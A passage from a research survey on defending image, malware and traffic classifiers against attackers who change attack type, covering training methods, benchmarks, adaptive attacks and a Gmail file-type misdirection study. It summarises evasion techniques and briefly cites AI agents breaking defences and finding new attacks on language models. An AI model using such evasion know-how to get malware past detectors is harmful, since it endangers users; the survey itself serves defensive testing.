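| 1 | No | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

With the larger limit, perceptual training alone reached 27.8% union accuracy against four attacks that it had not used, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The smaller limit preserved that accuracy but left the network vulnerable to warping. Adding the penalty removed most of that vulnerability and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.5 points. Without the penalty, the network trained with a limit of 0.5 was only 2.2% accurate under an LPIPS attack of the same size (last column), so training had not made it robust even within the perturbation set used in training.

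The penalty also helped ordinary adversarial training, though the results remained weak. For an 18-layer network trained on l-infinity noise, it raised union accuracy under stronger noise, warping and recolouring from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues also point out that the LPIPS set contains a large portion of the test attacks. Perceptual training therefore covers attacks that its designers did not list, as long as the result looks similar to the original, which a picture with a visible patch or heavy snow would not.

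### Varied training attacks for malware detectors

Visual similarity doesn't help with malware, because nobody looks at the altered file, but a defender can still vary the attacks used in training. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven Android malware detectors in *REPLICANT*. Their attacks add code from harmless apps to a malicious app without changing the malicious app's original behaviour.

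REPLICANT learns by trial and error which pieces to add. McFadden and colleagues compared it with an earlier greedy attack from Pierazzi's group, which adds the piece that seems most useful at each step. They adversarially trained each detector for 15 rounds on apps from one of the two attacks, then tested it against both. The attackers had full access to the detectors. The table gives average attack success rates.

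| Detectors trained on | REPLICANT | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Apps from the greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Detectors trained on REPLICANT's apps resisted the greedy attack better, on average, than detectors trained on the greedy attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of REPLICANT's apps. They collected successful apps throughout REPLICANT's learning, including its early and clumsy attempts, so the detectors trained on many versions of each malicious app. The greedy attack kept reusing a small group of code pieces. Two of the seven detectors, however, did slightly better against the greedy attack when they had trained on it.

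However, both attackers chose from the same collection of code pieces, so this tested a new attack algorithm, not a new attack type. In a further experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the collection and then gave the attackers the rest in stages. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against the detectors trained on its own apps, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against those trained on the greedy attack. Training on varied attacks gave good protection against a new way of choosing among known code pieces, but little once the attacker had many new ones.

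The protection also made ordinary detection worse initially. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, the average score was 80.4% for undefended detectors, 74.8% for those trained on REPLICANT's apps and 77.3% for those trained on the greedy attack's apps. Over three years, the detectors trained on REPLICANT's apps averaged 29.5%, slightly better than the 26.7% for undefended ones, but both figures are low because malware changed so much over that time.

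### Updating the classifier as attacks appear

A defender who can't anticipate an attack may still be able to respond to it quickly. Dai and Cianfarani's group describe this goal with two limits on the classifier's loss. Normally, the worst-case loss over all known attacks must stay below a strict limit. During a short grace period after a new attack appears, the loss may rise to a looser limit. For example, a company might tolerate a 90% error rate for a day if an update then brings it down to 60%.

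Their method first trains a network on one attack and then fine-tunes it each time another appears. Fine-tuning only on the newest attack can undo earlier training, so they add a penalty at both stages:

$$r(x) = \max_{z \in C(x)} \|h(z)-h(x)\|_2.$$

Here $h$ gives the class scores and $C(x)$ contains the altered versions of picture $x$ that the current attack allows, so $r(x)$ is the furthest the attack can move the scores from those of the unaltered picture. The penalty is the average of $r(x)$ over the training pictures, multiplied by a weight. It is closely related to variation regularisation, which compares two altered versions. If the unaltered picture also counts as an allowed version, the distance in variation regularisation is between one and two times $r(x)$.

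The theoretical reason is that both an old and a new attack start from the same unaltered picture. Suppose the loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit that the scores move. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the average losses under two attacks, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2 \le M\,(\bar r_1 + \bar r_2) + D,$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the averages of $r(x)$ under the two attacks over $n$ examples, and $D$ allows for using only a sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. With $M = 1$, if one attack moves the scores by 0.4 on average and the other by 0.9, their losses can differ by at most 1.3 plus $D$. Unlike the 2022 theorem, this one doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other. It has a similar gap, though. The penalty directly shrinks only the distance for the attack used in training, and the distance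 for an attack that nobody has seen may stay large.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with l2 noise first, then warping, l-infinity noise and recolouring. At each update, they used Croce and Hein's fine-tuning rule to choose among the known attacks, picking those with higher error more often. The union accuracy in the table covers all four attacks at every stage, including those not yet introduced.

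| Newest attack | Penalty | l2 | Warping | l-infinity | Recolouring | Union | Hours for this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | No | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| l2 | Yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| Warping | No | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 13.8% | 2.4 |
| Warping | Yes | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| l-infinity | No | 67.3% | 48.1% | 33.4% | 62.5% | 28.6% | 2.3 |
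| l-infinity | Yes | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Recolouring | No | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Recolouring | Yes | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |

The penalty made its largest difference before any update, when the classifier had been trained only on l2 noise. It raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 48.2% and union accuracy from 1.2% to 31.3%. The penalty also helped preserve robustness to l2 noise. Fine-tuning only on warping reduced accuracy under l2 noise by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 with it.

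The three updates together raised union accuracy by only 3.6 points, from 31.3% to 34.9%, and the first one halved it. Learning to resist warping reduced accuracy under l-infinity noise, the next attack to arrive, from 34.0% to 15.4%. A defender who tests only against known attacks would miss this kind of damage.

Training from scratch on all four attacks with the max strategy gave a slightly higher union accuracy, 37.4%, but took 61.1 hours, compared with 26.9 hours for all the stages with the penalty. Training from scratch on attacks drawn at random took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. Fine-tuning with max and no penalty reached 36.0%, and its stages also add up to about 27 hours. The penalty makes the response faster, since the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Most of the time it adds is in the initial training, before any update is urgent. On two other image collections, training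 from scratch gave better results than updating.

The penalty is also far from a general defence against attacks outside the sequence. On the twelve attacks described earlier, it raised the l2-trained network's union accuracy from 0.1% to 5.9%. Using random noise in the penalty instead of the worst-case alteration takes less computation and helped about as much in initial training, but it often did harm during fine-tuning.

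Malware detectors need regular updates, but McFadden and colleagues found that these updates can weaken a defence. REPLICANT attackers that had stopped learning succeeded 0.1% of the time against adversarially trained detectors, but 19.4% of the time after the detectors received monthly updates with new, unattacked apps. When the researchers also added attacked versions of the new malware to each update, the success rate was 0.6%, and the average F1 score over time was almost as high as with ordinary updates (49.0% compared with 49.8%).

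Real attackers also keep learning. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NETGUISE*, let both sides retrain in turn. Their classifier identifies an internet application from the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets, and the evader makes packets larger or delays them. The evasion rate fell from 82.4% to 43.5% over four rounds, but the drops shrank from 19.6 points in the first round to 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 in the next three. The absolute rates depend on the set-up. The evader could see all 30 packets before changing any, which made evasion easier than on a live connection. The classifier trained only on altered traffic from the latest round, and might have done better if it had kept older examples.

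Updating assumes much less about future attacks than broader training does, but the defender must notice the new attack, reproduce it well enough to train on it, and withstand the losses until the update is ready. The update may come too late to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### Making the attacker's changes useless

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses the third strategy. It starts from the changes a malware author can make to a finished Windows program, without trying to predict how an attacker will search for a successful alteration. Adding a section to the file is easy with existing tools, but removing an imported function usually requires the source code, which someone who rented or bought the malware may not have.

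They therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs of tampering like a missing signature. They combined these features with a monotone classifier, one whose suspicion score never falls when a feature rises. Let $\phi(P)$ be the features of a malicious program $P$, $f$ the classifier and $\tau$ the score at which it raises an alarm. If the attacker can turn $P$ into $P'$ only by changes that leave every feature the same or higher, then

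$$\phi(P) \le \phi(P') \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\phi(P')) \ge f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau.$$

A program that triggers the alarm will still trigger it after any combination of these changes, however large the alteration and whatever attack algorithm produced it. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every detector robust in this sense can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are suitably processed.

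The guarantee lowers detection quality because a monotone detector can't treat the presence of any feature as a sign that a program is harmless. Large harmless programs often import many functions, and the detector can't use those functions to lower a program's score. The table shows the loss in detection quality, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious programs that none of eight attacks got past the detector. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

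| Features | Detector | Detection quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hard-to-reduce | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 hard-to-reduce | Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 hard-to-reduce | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hard-to-reduce | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

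On the 40 features, the monotone detectors lost 16 to 21 points of detection quality. The ordinary detectors also resisted nearly every attack, so in this test the features gave most of the protection and the guarantee added very little. But each attack had only 60 seconds per program, and a stronger one might have shown a larger difference between the two kinds of detector. With EMBER's features, making the trees monotone didn't help at all, because an attacker can easily lower many of those features. For example, adding text to a program reduces the proportion of every byte value that the new text doesn't contain.

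Designers can recover some of the lost detection quality by using example attacks to learn which features are safe. If an attacker replaces a call to the function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, the first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so their sum stays the same. A system called ERDALT learns such combinations and feeds them into a monotone network. On EMBER's features, it reached 93.0% detection quality and 96.0% robustness, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network. A simpler method discarded every feature that any example attack had lowered. With a random forest, it reached 95.2% detection quality and resisted all the attacks in the test.

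These learned versions are weaker evidence about unforeseen attacks because the examples seem to have come from the same software package as the test attacks. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if training includes every kind of change the attacker can make.

Wu and colleagues' traffic classifier lost even more performance on unaltered traffic when they restricted its features. When it used only packet directions, which their evader could not change, evasion almost disappeared, but the classifier's F1 score on unaltered traffic fell by more than half.

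This strategy assumes that future attackers will remain unable to lower the protected features. It can cover new attack algorithms and unlimited amounts of known changes, which the other two strategies can't guarantee. But a malware author with the source code can remove an imported function or load it in a less visible way, after which the proof no longer applies. Gimenez and colleagues therefore state that the guarantee holds only if the defender updates the list of what attackers can do.

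## How should a defence be tested against an attacker who can choose?

Testers can't try every alteration that an attacker might use, so they run a list of attacks and count how many inputs the classifier still gets right. A successful attack proves that a harmful alteration exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. If the attacks on the list fool a classifier on 400 of 1,000 pictures, its robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 60%. Adding an attack that fools it on 50 more pictures lowers this limit to 55%, and no addition to the list can raise it.

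Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. This limit can be far above the true value if the attack algorithms search badly or if the list omits an attack type that the attacker can use.

### AutoAttack

Early tests of image classifiers mostly relied on projected gradient descent, which can miss successful alterations if the tester picks a poor step size or loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four algorithms that need no tuning.

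- Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the noise limit. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
- A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
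- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the most damaging change within the limit.
- The Square Attack, described earlier, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The different loss deals with a common cause of failure. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the scores of three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, $p_y$ is about 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, but $p_y$ then rounds to 1 and the gradient to zero, so a gradient search has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's loss is

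$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. It equals $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$ both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula to aim at particular classes, but that formula has the same property.

The table shows why a test needs several attack algorithms. It gives the accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity noise of about 8/255. The last column counts a picture as correct only if all four algorithms fail on it.

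| Lead developer | Developer's own test | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The Square Attack did the least damage to Mądry's network and the most to Xiao's. FAB didn't fool Xiao's network on any picture the network had classified correctly before the attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy below what the developers had reported for all but one of 49 networks with no random component, and to more than 10 points below for 13 of them.

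Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Its four algorithms all search the same perturbation set, so a good result for one norm doesn't show that a network resists other attack types. Gowal's network, described earlier, did far worse against AutoAttack with l1 noise than with l-infinity noise.

Even a good attack algorithm can give misleading results if the software is poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks, with the same limit on computation for every attack. Each attack's score shows how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Testers should therefore first run their software on a network whose robust accuracy is already well established.

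### When the standard test pursues the wrong goal

Some defences make AutoAttack aim for a result that doesn't help the attacker. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined defences that give every real class a spare copy, called a dummy class, so a network with ten classes has 20 outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards the "spare cat" output, and the system reports "cat" if either the "cat" or the "spare cat" output scores highest.

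AutoAttack tries to make any other output score higher than the correct class $y$. With $K$ real classes, and $y+K$ as the spare copy of $y$, a real success requires

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0.$$

Suppose an altered picture scores 4 for cat, 5 for spare cat and 3 for dog. The cat output no longer has the highest score, so AutoAttack's goal is met, but the system still answers "cat". To change that answer, the attacker needs to lower both cat scores below the dog score.

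Yu and colleagues' attack does this by weighting the two outputs according to their scores. The weight on the real class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

and the spare class gets $1-\alpha$. With scores of 4 and 5 and $c = 2$, the real class gets a weight of about 0.12. Most of the effort therefore goes into lowering the spare class, and the weights shift as the scores change.

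One dummy-class network was 58.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with l-infinity noise of up to 8/255. The new attack cut its accuracy to 32.0% with 100 steps and 29.5% with 1,000 steps, although AutoAttack had used 4,900 steps. The accuracy of two other dummy-class networks fell from 50.2% to 39.8% and from 57.2% to 31.3%.

The error is large enough to change which network a developer would choose. The 18-layer network described earlier, which Croce and Hein trained only on l-infinity noise, was 48.1% accurate under the same noise limit. The first dummy-class network, which also has 18 layers, scores about 10 points higher than that under AutoAttack but about 19 points lower under the attack designed for it. It classifies more unaltered pictures correctly (88.8% compared with 84.0%), so it may still suit a service that rarely faces attacks.

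### MultiRobustBench

A test across attack types also has to combine many results into a few figures. Dai and colleagues did this for 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks in MultiRobustBench. Their nine attack types are l1, l2 and l-infinity noise, two kinds of warping, recolouring, two alterations of a picture's JPEG-compressed form, and changes within a limited LPIPS distance. They ran each type at 20 strengths, giving 180 attacks per network and 2,880 results in all.

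Their first measure, the competitiveness ratio, compares a network $h$ with a specialist for each attack $P$. Let $\text{acc}(h,P)$ be the network's accuracy, and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ the accuracy of an 18-layer network trained on that attack, averaged over three training runs. The average and worst-case scores are

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

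The set $K$ contains the 180 attacks and the case of no attack. Here is a small example with three attacks:

| Attack | Network | Specialist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 noise | 60% | 75% | 80 |
| Recolouring | 45% | 60% | 75 |
| Warping | 2% | 40% | 5 |

The average score is 53.3 and the worst-case score is 5. A score can exceed 100 because a large network may outperform an 18-layer specialist.

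The second measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty $s(P)$ is the specialist's error rate. If $K_{\text{learner}}$ contains the attacks used in training, the constant is

$$\max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{learner}},\; P_2 \in K \\ 0 < |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le 3\%}} \frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

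Suppose the network above trained on the l2 noise, where the specialist's error is 25%. Under slightly stronger noise, the specialist's error is 27% and the network's accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. This pair gives $10/2 = 5$, or five points of accuracy lost for each added point of difficulty. Lower values are better, but the measure is fragile because the denominator can be tiny. If two specialists' errors differ by only 0.01 points, a 49-point difference in accuracy gives a constant of 4,900, and some published values are this large.

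The best average score in 2023 was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30:

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Average score | Worst-case score | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of noise, with extra data | 88.9% | 67.76 | Below 2.47 | 1,901 |
| l2 noise only, with extra data | 91.8% | 65.44 | Below 2.47 | 458 |
| Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.5% | Below 63.54 | 3.30 | 4,947 |
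| Perceptual training | 71.6% | Below 63.54 | 3.04 | 5,823 |

The second-best network on average had trained on a single attack type, so a network can score well on average despite very narrow training. The three networks that did best in the worst case ranked only fourth to sixth on average and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures. Warping was the hardest attack type to resist, and no network scored above 38.48 on average against one kind of warping or 50.35 against the other.

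Even the worst-case score is for an attacker who uses one attack at one strength on every picture, so union accuracy may be lower still. A worst-case score of 3.30 means that some attack left the network at most 3.3% accurate, so no network's union accuracy over the 180 attacks could have been above 3.3%, whereas guessing would get 10%.

Dai and colleagues also trained networks to see what affects the scores. With perceptual training, smaller networks generally did better than larger ones. Training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against one kind of warping. Adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average score but made little difference to the worst case, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed both worst-case results.

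The MultiRobustBench website lists the same nine attack types and 20 strengths, and ranks networks only on CIFAR-10 pictures. The 2023 scores predate RAMP and the other recent methods described earlier, so they don't show how well today's best defences would do.

### How attack strength affects the worst-case score

The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest attacks in the list. MultiRobustBench includes l-infinity noise of up to about 0.1, roughly three times the usual training limit of 8/255. Its l2 noise goes up to 2.5, five times the usual limit. Suppose a network and a specialist have these accuracies at three strengths:

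| Strength | Network | Specialist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 55% | 91 |
| Medium | 20% | 40% | 50 |
| High | 1% | 30% | 3 |

The same network has a worst-case score of 3 when the test includes the highest attack strength and 50 when it doesn't. The average changes less, from 48 to 70. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy adjusts for attacks that are hard for every network, but it doesn't show which strengths a real attacker could use.

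Very strong alterations may change what the picture shows. With enough noise, a person can't tell whether a picture contains a cat or a dog, so it is hardly a mistake for the network to answer "dog". A specialist's high accuracy shows that the altered pictures still contain information about the original label, but not that a person could see it. A low score is even less informative if the specialist does badly too. If the specialist is 12% accurate and the network 0.4%, the ratio is 3.3%, but the specialist is barely better than guessing.

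The low scores in MultiRobustBench are still a serious warning. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' l2-trained network, described earlier, had a union accuracy of only 0.1% when twelve attacks were each used at one strength. But a worst-case score is much more useful beside a curve of accuracy against strength for each attack type. These curves show the defence coverage, meaning the attack types and strengths at which a defence keeps a stated level of accuracy. To check that the strongest alterations are fair, testers can ask people to label a sample of the altered pictures.

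The scores may also be slightly too high because, to save time, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four algorithms for noise and left out the Square Attack.

### Designing an attack for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, but a weak one can mislead a tester as much as a fixed list of attacks can. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences. They point out that designers often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

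Their own method starts with reading the defence's paper and code and guessing why the defence might fail. They then choose a loss that expresses the attacker's goal, run a search, and use what they learn to improve the next attempt. They keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

The attack should include every part of the defence that affects the answer. For example, a filter that rounds each colour to the nearest tenth has a flat output between steps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker can't use it to guide the attack. The attacker can instead apply the real filter when computing the network's answer, but treat the filter as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. If the defence acts at random, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws. If the defence has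 many parts, disabling one or two is often enough to defeat it.

The loss also has to rise only when the attack gets closer to success. AutoAttack's loss did not meet this requirement on the dummy-class networks, where even a perfect search could have stopped at the spare class. Sometimes a different goal makes the search easier. To get past a detector, an attacker can alter a picture of a cat until its features inside the network match those of a real photograph of a dog, which leaves little unusual for the detector to find.

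Tramèr and colleagues also recommend trying several search methods, including some that don't use gradients. Xiao's defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture changes which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradients are useless for guiding an attack. The Square Attack succeeds on this network in the table above because it doesn't use gradients.

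Adversarial training also needs a strong attack. Many defences that combine it with another method turned out less robust than adversarial training alone, although designers often claim that adding it to their own method gives the benefits of both.

No single attack strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Beyond classifiers, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed tests often overstate how well defences protect language-model agents.

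### Recent tests of patch defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against visible patches that hide people from object detectors, programs that locate objects in a picture. The study used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors and produced 94 kinds of patch. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are right.

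| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The best three defences are within one point of each other on average, but almost 15 points apart in their worst cases. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet protected the detectors better. A test should therefore measure the whole system's final output, because a good result from one component doesn't guarantee a good result overall.

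Attacks adapted to the defences got past SAC easily but barely affected PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a large and complex component that makes gradients hard to use. This is a reason to doubt that resistance, because one would expect the same from gradient masking, and a search without gradients might find patches that defeat PAD. The same doubt applies to DIFFender, whose resistance they attribute to its randomness.

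### A query defence scored by the better of two attacks

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tested GCD, a defence against attackers who repeatedly query a classifier and use its scores. GCD leaves the top label unchanged but alters the scores to steer the attacker in a poor direction. The researchers compared GCD with AAA, which also reshapes the scores, and RLS, which rescales them at random.

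Researchers ran two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One averages ten answers to cancel out randomness. The other, called Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. They ranked the defences by the success rate of whichever attack worked better against each one. The last column adds the range in which the success rate must lie if the attacker can choose between the two attacks for each picture.

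| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | More successful | Choosing for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5–62.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% | 36.2–59.7% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 30.1–54.2% |

AAA would have ranked first under averaging alone, and RLS under Pendulum alone. Scoring each defence by the more successful attack is therefore clearly better than using just one, and it favours GCD. But this assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every picture. The ranges in the last column overlap, so the ranking could change if the attacker chose separately for each picture.

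Neither attack seems well suited to GCD. GCD always gives the same answer to a repeated query, so averaging can't help. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against GCD on the same network, with l-infinity noise. If the adaptive versions used the same noise limit, both did worse than the attack they were meant to improve, and the attack success rate against GCD should be at least 33.8%.

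An attacker can also avoid the defence altogether by using only labels. GCD never changes the top label, so a label-only attack gets the same answers as it would from the undefended network. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on score-based attacks because these usually need fewer queries. But an attacker with enough queries can switch to a label-only attack, so a full test of GCD should include one.

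### Can AI agents do the testing?

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, every new defence could get an expert test with little effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures whether they can. The agent receives a description of an image defence and its code, and has to produce altered pictures that defeat it. The researchers searched hundreds of thousands of papers and got the defences from 46 of them to run, which gave 51 real implementations. They added 24 implementations of published defences that had been rewritten for a Google self-study course to be easy to analyse.

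In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Results on the exercises poorly predicted skill on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences.

Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. This probably made little difference, because even giving an agent the attack paper didn't improve its results much. A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, since the researchers may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

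These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents can probably do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered new algorithms for attacking language models that outperform more than 30 existing ones. Developers can now expect attackers to have help from such agents, and should use them to test their own defences before release, although an agent's failure to break a defence still doesn't prove that it is secure.

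### A test procedure

The following procedure puts these lessons together for an attacker who can change attack type:

1. State the perturbation sets before testing. List the attack types and strengths, what the attacker knows, how many tries they get, and whether they may combine types. Check a sample of the strongest alterations, by asking people to label the pictures or by running the altered programs.

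2. Build a table with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. Include an undefended classifier, to show that the attacks work, and a specialist for each type, to show what accuracy is possible. Use several algorithms for each attack type, at least one of them without gradients.

3. Save the result for every input, and use these results to compute union accuracy. Report the uncertainty too. With 1,000 inputs and a union accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. If an attack fails on all of 200 inputs, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%.

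4. Design at least one attack for each defence, covering the whole system, including any filter, router or random draw. If the adaptive attack does less damage than an ordinary one, it needs more work. Add the successes of both to the union.

5. Try combinations of attack types, with a shared budget and with each type at its full limit, and report the two separately. Choose strong components. Dai and colleagues object that a composite test of whole-picture changes in colour and angle says little about robustness to multiple attacks, because pixel-by-pixel recolouring and warping are much more effective and less noticeable.

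6. Keep some attack types out of both training and design decisions until the end. Zheng and colleagues did a narrower version of this with two patch designs. They retrained three defences on a large, varied collection that excluded both designs. Against one of these, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4. Once developers change a defence in response to a held-out attack, they need a new one for the next test.

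7. Report errors on unaltered inputs and the defender's running costs. PAD looked strong in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, but it took about 30 seconds per picture. In tests with printed patches, it often mistook people for patches and so caused the detector to miss them.

8. Report the attacker's effort as a curve of success against the number of queries, edits or hours. An average over successful attacks can be misleading. In Javeri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, successful Square Attacks with l-infinity noise took 112 queries on average against the undefended network and only 11 against GCD. This doesn't mean that GCD made attacks easier, since the success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly on pictures that needed very few queries.

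## What does adaptive choice mean for classifiers in use today?

A classifier in use is usually one part of a larger system, so an attacker can choose which part to attack as well as how. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues demonstrated this on Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

### Gmail's malware detection

Gmail can't afford to run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, so it checks files in three stages:

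1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. File-type classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, work out what kind of file it is.
3. A scanner that specialises in that kind of file, such as PDFs or Windows programs, looks for subtler signs of malware.

Magika identifies a file's type but doesn't judge whether the file is harmful. If it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs. The attacker then avoids the PDF scanner, which is much harder to fool. Filters in series don't have this weakness, because each one checks every input.

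One weak stage can greatly reduce how much a system catches. Suppose, for illustration, that the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 10%. If an attacker can misdirect 90% of their PDFs to the other scanners, the system catches only $0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 18.5\%$ of them, even though the PDF scanner is unchanged. If the attacker can misdirect only 20%, the system catches 78%.

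Magika is open source, and Gmail was running the public version, so the researchers had full knowledge of the model. They altered files in seven common formats while keeping each file valid and working. Changing up to 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, and more changes made it misidentify all of them. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes is a larger share of what it reads than of most whole files.

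The researchers also got one malicious PDF through Gmail's entire detection system to a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks in a way that might make a recipient less likely to open the file. The 90% therefore measures how often Magika failed, and nobody has published how much malware Gmail as a whole would have let through.

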